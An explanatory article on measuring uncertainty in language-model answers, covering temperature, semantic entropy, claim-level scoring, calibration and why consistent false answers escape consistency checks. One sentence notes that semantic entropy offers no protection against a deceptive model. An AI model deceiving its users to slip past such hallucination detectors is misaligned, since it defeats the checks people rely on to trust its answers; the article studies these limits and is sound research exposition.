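# Uncertainty about a whole answer and uncertainty about the facts in it

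## Would the model repeat the answer, and are its facts true?

A large language model generates text by random sampling, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers in uncertainty quantification, which tries to measure how much a model's output can be trusted, rely heavily on this variation. Agreement among ten responses to one question suggests that the answer is reliable, and disagreement suggests guessing, but a model can also repeat a false answer every time or give a true one only once.

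In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, what happened to Google in June 2007. GPT-4 answered that Google announced its mobile operating system, Android, but that happened in November 2007. GPT-4 gave the same wrong answer every time they asked. Any method that measures confidence by how much the responses agree would give this false claim a high score.

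The model would produce the Android sentence again, even though the sentence is false. Anyone with access to the model can check whether it repeats the sentence by asking again, but checking the date requires a source outside the model.

In other cases, variation between a model's answers is a good reason to doubt all of them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to give it only "If you know". In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

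"Answer uncertainty" here means how widely a model's possible responses to a prompt are spread, and "factuality uncertainty" means how likely each statement in a given response is to be false. Neither term is established. Papers usually write "response-level" and "claim-level", as *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) does. Those terms make a slightly different distinction, because they describe how much text a score covers. For example, Bouchard and colleagues split a response into claims, score each one, and then combine the results into a response-level score. Researchers also differ in how they use "uncertainty" and "confidence". Shorinwa and colleagues note that some apply "uncertainty" to the prompt alone and "confidence" to the prompt together with a particular response, while many others treat uncertainty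 and a lack of confidence as the same thing.

### How a model draws a response

Models generate text in tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the software draws a token according to those probabilities. The software then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. A sampled response is the result of one complete run of these draws.

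Temperature controls how random the draws are. The software divides the scores by the temperature T before applying softmax (*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, 2025), which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Higher temperatures make them more even, while lower temperatures concentrate them on the most likely options. At T = 0, the choice is in theory fixed (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025).

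Suppose a model about to name a month gives June a probability of 60%, November 30% and May 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. The order stays the same, so if a false month is the most likely at one temperature, it is the most likely at all of them, and lowering the temperature makes the model repeat the error more often.

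Raising the temperature can help expose an error that the model would otherwise repeat, but only to a point, according to Shorinwa and colleagues, because too much randomness defeats the purpose of looking at variation. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as the temperature rose, across all models and datasets, with ten responses sampled per question at each of several temperatures. The experiment used only questions that the models had already answered correctly, so accuracy had little room to rise. Still, it shows that a higher temperature can disrupt correct answers as well as wrong ones.

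Temperature is also a less dependable control than the formula suggests. Commercial services can return different text even at temperature zero, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Some models no longer accept the setting. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, lists it as ignored for Claude Opus 4.7. Answer uncertainty therefore always depends on the particular settings used, which have no effect on the date Google announced Android.

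### When two responses count as the same

"Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer, but a simple count of matching strings would treat them as disagreeing. Researchers instead compare meanings using entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A program takes a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neither. Two responses count as having the same meaning if each entails the other, given the question.

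The program doing the sorting is usually another language model, and its mistakes add some error to every measure of agreement in meaning. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) labelled by hand whether the source text entailed each of 80 claims. A specialised entailment model disagreed with their labels in 32 cases under one configuration and 12 under another. A general-purpose model with a prompt written for the task disagreed in five.

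Entropy measures how spread out the possible answers are. If they have probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p ln p, the negative sum of each probability times its natural logarithm. Ten sampled responses that all give the same answer have an entropy of zero. An even split between two answers gives about 0.69, and ten different answers give about 2.30. Semantic entropy is the entropy computed after grouping responses with the same meaning. For the Android question, it would be at or near zero, the lowest possible value, even though the answer is five months off.

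### One score, six claims

A single date is right or wrong as a whole. Longer responses rarely are. Suppose a model returns this biography of an invented chemist:

> Ines Halvorsen grew up in Bergen, studied chemistry in Oslo and joined the university's staff in 1962. She wrote a textbook on polymers, won a national science prize in 1978 and retired in 1989.

That is roughly six claims. Suppose too that Halvorsen grew up in Trondheim, not Bergen, and that everything else is right. The text's factual precision, the share of its claims that are true, is five sixths, or about 83%. That figure is correct, but it doesn't help a reader decide what to strike out, because it would be the same if Bergen were right and the prize were wrong.

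Measuring how much repeated biographies agree does not solve this problem, and it adds another. One response may focus on the textbook and the next on Halvorsen's family, so the texts differ without contradicting each other, while Bergen may appear in all of them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in real biographies in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, where resampled sentences often covered a different part of the person's life. They therefore split 21 biographies into 150 factual claims and examined each claim separately.

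Uncertainty scores for whole passages can also be low when the samples clearly contradict each other. In a case study, *LUQ* (2024) compares two sets of biographies from the model Yi-34B-Chat. Passage-level methods gave both sets low uncertainty, although the second contained many false statements and its samples disagreed about the subject's nationality. This can happen because biographies of one person resemble each other as texts even when their facts conflict. The case study covers only two hand-picked cases with three samples each, so it cannot show how often this happens.

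A stricter verdict, which passes a response only if everything in it is true, loses even more information. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) compare two biographies, one with two thirds of its facts supported and the other with a tenth. The strict verdict gives both a zero. When they had people check ChatGPT's biographies against Wikipedia, the average response contained 34.7 facts, or 4.4 per sentence, and about 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so even judging each sentence as a whole is too coarse. The error rates are for ChatGPT in 2023, but the same difficulty arises in any text with several facts in a sentence. *U-Lens* (2026), which concerns how people read long responses, also describes errors as spread over many small facts, and *SeSE* (2025) scores long responses claim by claim for that reason.

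### What counts as a claim

A claim is a statement that someone can check as true or false on its own, which excludes advice, questions and most opinions. Claimify, a system built by Metropolitansky and Larson, for example, extracts claims from an answer in stages. Software first splits the answer into sentences. A language model then removes whatever nobody could verify and sets aside any sentence that is still ambiguous in context. Finally, it breaks the remaining text into claims that make sense on their own, putting any details it added from the context in brackets.

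Each step can distort the result, so Metropolitansky and Larson propose three tests: the source text must entail every claim, the claims together must cover everything verifiable in the source, and no claim may lose context that would change the verdict on it. In their example, John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" leaves out the topic, so it might fail a fact-check if Smith opposes regulation of something else, even though the original sentence was accurate.

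People also disagree about which sentences contain any factual claim. In their first practice round of sorting sentences this way, three annotators reached an agreement of 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussing their disagreements, they reached 0.72.

There is also no natural place to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim for each state. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could extract three more claims: that some state bans plastic bags, that California bans something, and that California exists. If only California had such a ban, the undivided sentence would score zero out of one, the two state claims would score one out of two, and all five claims would score four out of five. Factual precision would rise from 0% to 80% with no change to the model's text, so a precision figure means little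 without the splitting rule used to compute it.

### Judging a score

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of being right. If a method gives many claims a confidence of 0.8, 80% of them should be true, and the same should hold at every other level. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

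A method can do well on calibration or ranking and fail at the other. If a method gives every claim a confidence of five sixths in a large set of biographies like Halvorsen's, each with one false claim in six, its calibration is perfect. But its AUROC is 0.5, because all the claims are tied and the scores can't help find the errors. If it instead gives every true claim 0.99 and every false one 0.98, the ranking is perfect, but anyone who trusted the scores would believe nearly every claim, including the false ones.

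An AUROC for whole answers measures how well a method's scores separate the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong, so a reader can't use it to tell which sentence of a biography to distrust.

### Errors that change and errors that stay

Farquhar and colleagues call an answer a "confabulation" if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number used to start the random sampling. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, under identical instructions. A blog post from their research group, OATML, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, suggests checking whether an answer is arbitrary by asking again with a different seed and seeing if the answer changes.

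That test does not catch systematic errors. Farquhar and colleagues list several sources of these errors, including training data that contains common misconceptions and reasoning that fails in the same way each time. Android in June 2007 behaves like a systematic error, and the three birthdays behave like confabulations.

One reason models get birthdays wrong, according to Kalai and colleagues, is that birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, their analysis predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Missing facts do not always make wrong answers vary from sample to sample, and faulty methods do not always make them repeat, so whether an error varies does not by itself reveal its cause. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked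 DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which requires counting rather than recall. Over ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on one standard question set. The share that kept the same meaning is at least as large, because this figure counts only identical outputs. Shorinwa and colleagues say that agreement between answers is often a good predictor of factuality, given enough samples. However, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) recounts several recent experiments in which models gave consistent but wrong answers. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's news release on the 2024 work, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’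 generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, that the method does not catch consistent mistakes and that the most dangerous failures are the confident, systematic ones.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense to the 2024 paper, although Yarin Gal is an author of both. They call a confident error a confabulation if no rewording, change of instruction or sampling setting corrects it, and a "semantic illusion" if any of these brings out the right answer. The sotorasib mistake is a confabulation in the 2024 sense and a semantic illusion in the 2026 one. The Android mistake would be a confabulation in the 2026 sense unless some rewording brought out the right answer. The birthdays could be confabulations in both senses, since the dates keep changing and may never be right.

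Kim and colleagues' definition depends on whether any sample contains a correct answer, so applying it requires an answer key. Farquhar and colleagues look for changes in the answer from sample to sample, which anyone can see without knowing the correct answer.

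## What probability theory says about whole answers and single facts

It is easy to count how often a model repeats itself, but working out what that count implies about the facts requires some probability theory. The answer depends on whether the question is about the whole response or one claim in it.

### All of the facts, or most of them

Suppose a response contains 20 claims and each is 95% likely to be true. On average, 19 of them are true (20 × 0.95 = 19), whether or not the errors are related. The chance that all 20 are true depends on how the errors are related. If they are independent, meaning that one claim being false doesn't change the chance that the others are false, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

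Errors in a biography are unlikely to be independent. A model might confuse the subject with a namesake and get every claim wrong. If that happens in 5% of responses and the other responses contain no errors, each claim is still 95% likely to be true, but 95% of responses are flawless. If instead every response contains exactly one false claim, and each of the 20 claims is equally likely to be the false one, each claim is still 95% likely to be true, but no response is flawless.

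If a response makes 20 claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is between zero and 95%. It can't exceed 95% because all 20 claims can't be true more often than any single one is. It can fall to zero because the chance of at least one error can be as high as the sum of the separate chances, and 20 × 5% is 100%. Most real cases probably lie in between. For example, if the model writes about the wrong person in 4% of responses and its remaining errors are independent, about 78% of responses are flawless.

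The chance that a whole response is true also depends on its length. Min and colleagues counted 34.7 facts in an average ChatGPT biography. If each fact had a 95% chance of being true and errors were independent, only about 17% of biographies that long would be entirely true. Under the same assumption, each claim in a 20-claim response would need to be about 99.7% likely to be true for the response to have a 95% chance of being entirely true. A response can therefore have a low score even when each of its claims is very likely to be true. Anyone who multiplies claim scores to get a response score is assuming that errors are independent.

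### What varies when a response varies

Entropy, the measure of spread introduced earlier, has a useful property called the chain rule. The entropy of two choices together equals the entropy of the first plus the average entropy of the second once the first is known. A response involves at least three choices: which facts to mention, what value to give for each (a year, a place, a name), and how to word it all. So

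H(response) = H(facts mentioned) + H(values | facts mentioned) + H(wording | facts and values)

where H stands for entropy and the vertical bar means "given". The equation is exact as long as the text itself settles which facts it mentions and which values it gives. The figures below are in bits, which come from using logarithms to base 2. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, or 0.69 in the natural logarithms used earlier.

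Suppose a model writes one sentence about Ines Halvorsen, the invented chemist from earlier. It mentions either her textbook or her prize, with equal probability, which gives one bit of uncertainty. When it mentions the prize, it dates it to 1978 or 1979 with equal probability. That is another bit, but only in half of the responses, so it adds half a bit on average. Each version has two equally likely wordings, which adds one more bit. The total is 2.5 bits, of which only the half bit from the date concerns anything that could be false.

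If a model writes a person's biography by picking 10 facts at random from the same 20 true ones each time, it has 184,756 possible selections, or about 17.5 bits of entropy, and none contains an error. A model that returns the same false biography word for word every time has 0 bits of entropy. Anyone who treated high entropy as a warning sign would therefore trust the second model over the first.

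Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, make the same three-way split for each word a model writes. They argue that only uncertainty about the value bears on truth, since leaving out a claim or using a synonym doesn't make a text less factual. Their method, claim-conditioned probability, tries to remove the other two kinds. It uses an entailment model to compare the word the model chose with its most likely alternatives. An alternative counts as the same value if swapping it in gives a text that entails the original, and as a rival value if the new text contradicts the original. Otherwise, the method treats the alternative as part of a different claim and ignores it. The score is the probability of the chosen value divided by the combined probability of that value and its rivals.

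For example, suppose a model has written "Halvorsen won a prize in" and the probabilities for the next word are 30% for "1978", 10% for "1979", 40% for "chemistry" and 20% for "Norway". "Chemistry" and "Norway" would have started other claims, so the method drops them and divides the 30% for "1978" by the 40% total for the two years, which gives 75%. The method then multiplies the scores of a claim's words to get the overall confidence in the claim.

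Removing the other two kinds of uncertainty made errors easier to find, as it should if they are noise. On biographies from the open model Vicuna 13B, with people's judgements as the standard, the method had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.69 for the entropy of the next word, which mixes all three kinds. This comparison is based on about 100 claims. Fadeeva and colleagues warn that their method reflects only the internal state of the model, which may have learned from false text.

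Methods that compare whole responses face a similar problem. Grouping responses by meaning, as semantic entropy does, removes the wording term in principle but leaves in the choice of facts. In practice, even the wording is hard to remove. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested standard tools for comparing answers on sets of 1,000 pairs. A general-purpose tool for comparing sentences hid disagreement about facts. When each pair was a correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed, such as "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid", it gave an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. An entailment model made the opposite mistake and treated differences in phrasing as disagreement, giving an average of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length.

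### Surprise and truth

The mathematics behind these measures does not depend on whether a message is true. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory, Claude Shannon wrote that the meaning of messages is "irrelevant to the engineering problem" of transmitting them. His theory treats a message as a selection from a set of possible messages. If N messages are equally likely, a natural measure of the information in one of them is the logarithm of N, so picking one out of 1,024 gives 10 bits.

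The information content of a language model's response is −log₂ p(response | prompt). A response the model was certain to give has zero bits of information, a response with a probability of 1/2 has one bit, and a response with a probability of 1/1,024 has ten. Entropy is the average information content of all the responses the model could give, weighted by their probabilities.

Information content in this sense measures surprise. A true sentence and a false one have the same information content if the model was equally likely to write them. When researchers weight claims by informativeness, they mean something closer to the everyday sense, in which an informative statement tells the reader a lot.

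Surprise also grows with length. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so their information contents add up. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has an information content of about 15 bits and a probability of roughly 1 in 38,000. This low probability is no reason to doubt the response, since the model could have expressed the same facts in thousands of other ways, each of them also improbable.

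Entropy is calculated only from a model's probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which answer is true. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three candidate years for an event. The entropy is about 1.16 bits whichever year is correct. But a sampled answer is right 70% of the time if the first year is correct, 20% if the second is, and 10% if the third is. If the event happened in some other year, the model is always wrong.

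The same goes for any score computed only from the model's probabilities or from comparing its samples. This includes scores from the comparison tool that Hoche and colleagues trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect. The finished tool takes only the question and the answers as input, and they note that it groups answers that agree, whether or not those answers are correct.

### What calibration adds

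To infer accuracy from entropy, one has to assume something about how the model's probabilities relate to the world, usually that they are calibrated.

Suppose a model gives its three candidate answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on each of a large set of questions. If these probabilities are calibrated, the first candidate is correct for 70% of the questions, the second for 20% and the third for 10%. A model that always returns its top answer is right 70% of the time. A model that samples its answer draws the first candidate 70% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases. It draws the second 20% of the time and is right in 20% of those cases, and it draws the third 10% of the time and is right in 10% of those. Its accuracy is therefore 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54%.

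Under the same assumption, a value that appears in every possible sample has a probability of 1 and must be true. If that value is wrong, the model is miscalibrated. For example, if GPT-4 would always have given the same wrong month for the Android announcement, it was miscalibrated on that question.

The inference is weaker with only a few samples. A value with a probability of 90% has about a 35% chance of appearing in all of ten samples, and a calibrated model is wrong about such values one time in ten. We should therefore expect some unanimous errors even from a calibrated model, and only an excess of them is evidence of miscalibration.

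Calibration is also a property of a set of questions, so it can hide consistent errors on one kind of question. A calibrated model that is 95% confident on each of 1,000 questions should get about 50 wrong. If those 50 are the questions about popular misconceptions, the model is calibrated over the full set but wrong on every one of them. The overall figure doesn't help a user who mostly asks about such topics.

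Lowering the temperature makes a single answer more accurate, but it also makes agreement between answers a worse guide to the truth. If the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are calibrated at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 changes them to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The first candidate is still true for only 70% of the questions, so the model is now overconfident. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the first candidate, so the entropy is zero even though the model is wrong on 30% of the questions. The accuracy of a single answer rises from 54% at a temperature of 1 to about 65% at 0.5 and 70% at zero.

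### Whether models meet the assumption

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested calibration at the level of meaning. For each question, they sampled 50 responses at temperature 1, grouped them by answer, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

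They also offer an explanation of why a model might pass without anyone training it to. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its penalty is the information content of the actual text under its own probabilities. Suppose that on some set of two-answer questions it puts 70% on its favoured answer but is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is about 1.004 bits per question. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.971. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should make such easy improvements as long as the model can predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed, even if it can't tell which answer is correct. They proved parts of this argument and left other parts as conjecture.

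The experiments mostly support this. Across more than 650 combinations of model, question set and response style, nearly all base models (those that have only been pretrained) were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters. The question sets covered trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics.

Further training often undid this, and many models trained as assistants were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both better calibrated than a version trained further on pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. The 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 example suggests why. If training rewards a model only for being right, the model scores 54 points per 100 questions by sampling and 70 by always giving its top answer, so training pushes it towards giving the same answer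 every time.

Reasoning before answering can also break calibration, because the model often can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. On grade-school mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even though many samples gave a different answer.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also finds that training for instruction-following hurts calibration. In six pairs of models, it raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. Putting the question in the chat format that assistants use added another 2.7%. Most people use models trained and prompted this way, and the assumption that would let them treat agreement as accuracy is weakest for these models.

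A perfectly calibrated model can still be inaccurate. If a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, it is calibrated but wrong 99.7% of the time. But its entropy is high, about 8.5 bits, so its answers change when someone repeats the question, as with the three dates for Kalai's birthday.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an earlier version of the bound on birthday errors. In this version, the rate of false statements is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, minus the model's miscalibration, minus two terms that are usually small. If that share is 20%, a model that gets only 5% wrong must be miscalibrated by about 15 percentage points. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) uses this trade-off to reduce false statements by deliberately miscalibrating models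 so that they concentrate on well-learned facts. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", though it would then be a poor model of its training text.

### Several valid answers, or missing knowledge

Researchers often divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world, and extra knowledge can't remove it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no training data would improve on a prediction of 50% heads. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data can reduce it. Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, and it answered 6 instead of 5. They class this uncertainty as epistemic because training on the relevant data could remove it.

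With language models, aleatoric uncertainty often means that a question has several valid answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) mentions the question "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are accepted answers. A model that gives each answer half the time makes no mistakes, but its entropy is one bit, the same as that of a model that splits evenly between two wrong birthdays.

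This makes scores based on variation less reliable. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained small networks to predict a model's errors from its uncertainty scores. When the model was asked how many levels Pac-Man has, the network given only semantic entropy predicted a 73.8% chance of error, although both 256 and 21 are valid answers, depending on whether one counts all levels or only those before the difficulty stops rising. Adding an estimate of the question's ambiguity lowered the predicted chance to zero. They also cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues (2025) that agreement between samples is guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty.

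Yadkori and colleagues (2024) proposed a test called iterative prompting to tell whether a model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because the question has several valid answers. The test puts one answer into the prompt and asks the question again. In their example, the prompt asks for the capital of the UK and repeats many times that another possible answer is Paris. A model that has learned the fact well should keep answering London. If it soon switches to Paris, it had not learned the fact well. If a question has several valid answers, adding one of them to the prompt should make little difference to how often the model gives each.

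The score is the mutual information between successive answers, which measures how much they depend on each other. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often. If the first answer doesn't affect the second, the mutual information is zero, which suggests that both answers are valid. If the model always repeats its first answer, the mutual information is one bit, and if it does so 90% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Ordinary entropy is one bit in all three cases.

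The test assumes that a model's choice among valid answers is unaffected by those already in the prompt, which may not be true. Asked to name a French city after a prompt that mentions Paris, a model might reasonably answer Lyon to avoid repetition, and the score would count this as missing knowledge.

Results so far are mixed. Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, found that the score was strongly related to their own measure of epistemic uncertainty on trivia and mathematics questions. But their measure is the entropy of a model's answers after it has checked its own work, so this shows that two measures of variation agree. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested the score against actual errors, and it did badly. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well a score picks out answers to withhold, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-14B, iterative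 prompting scored 0.204 on a trivia set and 0.014 on a set with many ambiguous questions, the kind it was designed for. Semantic entropy scored 0.641 and 0.421 on the same sets.

### Confident false belief

Even if the test worked perfectly on ambiguous questions, it would miss a false answer that never changes. The mutual information between two answers can't exceed the entropy of either one. If a model answers "June 2007" whatever the prompt suggests, the entropy and the score are both zero, as they are for a model that always answers "London."

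Aleatoric uncertainty doesn't cover this case, because Google announced Android in only one month. Epistemic uncertainty seems to cover it by definition, since the model lacks a piece of knowledge that more data could supply. The trouble is in how people measure it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, start from a standard result in statistics, which splits a model's expected error into three parts:

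expected error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the randomness in the world, or aleatoric uncertainty. Variance and bias describe what would happen if we trained the same kind of model many times, on different samples of data and with different random starting points. Variance is how much the resulting models would differ from one another, and bias is how far their average prediction would be from the truth. Both are epistemic uncertainty because they result from imperfect knowledge. Standard methods estimate only part of the variance and don't estimate the bias, since measuring it would require knowing the truth.

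Suppose ten models learn from text that often gives the wrong month for Android, and all ten answer June. Their answers have a large bias but zero variance, so an estimate of epistemic uncertainty based on how much the models differ would be zero.

Jiménez and colleagues show the effect on artificial data, where they know the true values. They trained a group of small neural networks to fit a curve that is hard to learn in one region, where the data has almost no noise. The networks made a systematic error there, but the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low while the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty rose, so the method counted their error as noise in the data. They tested numerical predictions, not language models, but the argument applies to any estimate based on variation alone.

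*Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts the main point but disputes the conclusion. It proves that if a model's estimates of its own epistemic uncertainty are calibrated, their spread can't contain the bias, but it argues that such estimates can still be trusted locally. The disagreement is about how useful the estimates are. That again depends on calibration, which users can't check without correct answers to compare against.

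Comparing different models can recover some of the missing information. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) looked at questions on which a model's own samples varied little, and found that other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. Comparing models can therefore reveal some errors that repeated sampling from one model misses. The paper calls variation within one model aleatoric and disagreement between models epistemic, which doesn't match the definitions above. The comparison helps only when the models make different mistakes. If they all learned the same wrong date from the same websites, they would agree on it.

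## Tests of scores for the whole response

Researchers test a score for whole responses by computing it on many questions with known answers and checking whether wrong responses get worse scores than right ones. Some scores need only one response, while others compare several sampled responses to the same question.

### From token probabilities to semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy. In an example from the paper, a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1.

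The simplest score is the sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of a response's tokens. For the response "Paris" it is 0.5, which makes the answer look as likely to be wrong as right, although the model names Paris 90% of the time across all wordings.

Perplexity adjusts for length by averaging over tokens. For a response of N tokens with probabilities p, it is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p). A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means its average uncertainty was that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. If "Paris" is one token with a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2. If "It's Paris" is three tokens with a combined probability of 0.4, its perplexity is about 1.36. By this measure the model is more confident in "It's Paris", even though that response is less likely and gives the same answer.

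Another approach is to sample several responses and average the similarity of every pair. Kuhn and colleagues measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and compares it with their lengths. ROUGE-L can score answers that disagree as more similar than answers that agree. "It's Paris" and "It's London" get 0.5 out of 1, while "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" get 0.29. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) gives this dependence on wording as the reason researchers began to group responses by meaning.

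Semantic entropy does this in three steps. First, the software samples several responses, usually ten. It then puts the first response in a group and compares each later response with one member of every existing group. If the two responses entail each other, the new one joins that group. A response that matches no group starts a new one. Finally, the software adds up the probabilities of the responses in each group and computes the entropy of the totals. In the example, the two Paris answers form a group with a probability of 0.9, which reduces the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33.

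For commercial models that don't provide their probabilities, the discrete version of semantic entropy uses each group's share of the samples instead. If nine of ten samples are "Paris" and one is "London", the entropy is again 0.33.

The grouping is fairly accurate for short answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 cases by hand and found that the entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another. Whether a grouping is a mistake can depend on the question. In a blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe how the software grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", although the question asked which of them encephalitis inflames.

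### Short-answer results

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models from 2022. They used about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 questions from CoQA, in which the model answers questions about a passage. With the largest model they tried, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, higher than both ungrouped entropy and word similarity. Counting the groups instead gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten samples formed 3.89 groups on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

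In their 2024 paper, Farquhar and colleagues moved to newer models and to answers about a sentence long. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, arithmetic problems and queries from Google searches. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. The AUROC was 0.691 for ungrouped entropy, 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activations, and 0.698 for showing the model some alternative answers and then asking whether its own was true.

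All of these models are more than three years old, and the ranking may not hold for current ones. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that asking the model worked better as models got larger, and suggested that it might become more competitive in very capable ones. They also estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering the question once.

Kuhn and colleagues write that their method does not protect against a deceptive model. Farquhar and colleagues also list the systematic errors described earlier as a limit. Their tests counted such errors as failures of the method, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a large share of all errors, because semantic entropy beat a classifier that could in principle also detect other kinds. That doesn't quite follow, because the classifier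 may have been a poor detector.

### Why grouping fails on long text

The software can put correct answers in separate groups because some give more detail than others, and this problem gets worse with length. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software separated these answers because the full date entails the year but not the reverse. It flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, although every sample shown was correct.

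Two long responses almost never entail each other, because one includes a fact that the other leaves out. For example, a biography of Ines Halvorsen that leaves out her textbook doesn't entail one that mentions it, even if the two agree on everything else.

Suppose ten sampled biographies of a woman make the same 19 claims, but each gives a different year for her prize. No two of them entail each other, so they form ten equal groups, and the discrete semantic entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). If the ten biographies shared no facts at all, they would also form ten groups, and the entropy would be the same. This is the highest value that ten samples can give, so the score can't be used to distinguish a single doubtful year from a completely invented biography.

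The ceiling is easy to reach. Suppose two biographies have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each of 35 claims. They would agree on all 35 only about 2.5% of the time. Ten sampled biographies make 45 pairs, so on average about one pair would agree on every claim.

*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports that the number of groups rises strongly with response length, and that newer models tend to write longer responses. It also notes that the discrete score becomes a constant as the number of groups approaches the number of samples. The version that uses the model's probabilities can still vary, but when each group contains one response, the variation comes from the probability of each whole text, which depends on wording and length as well as facts.

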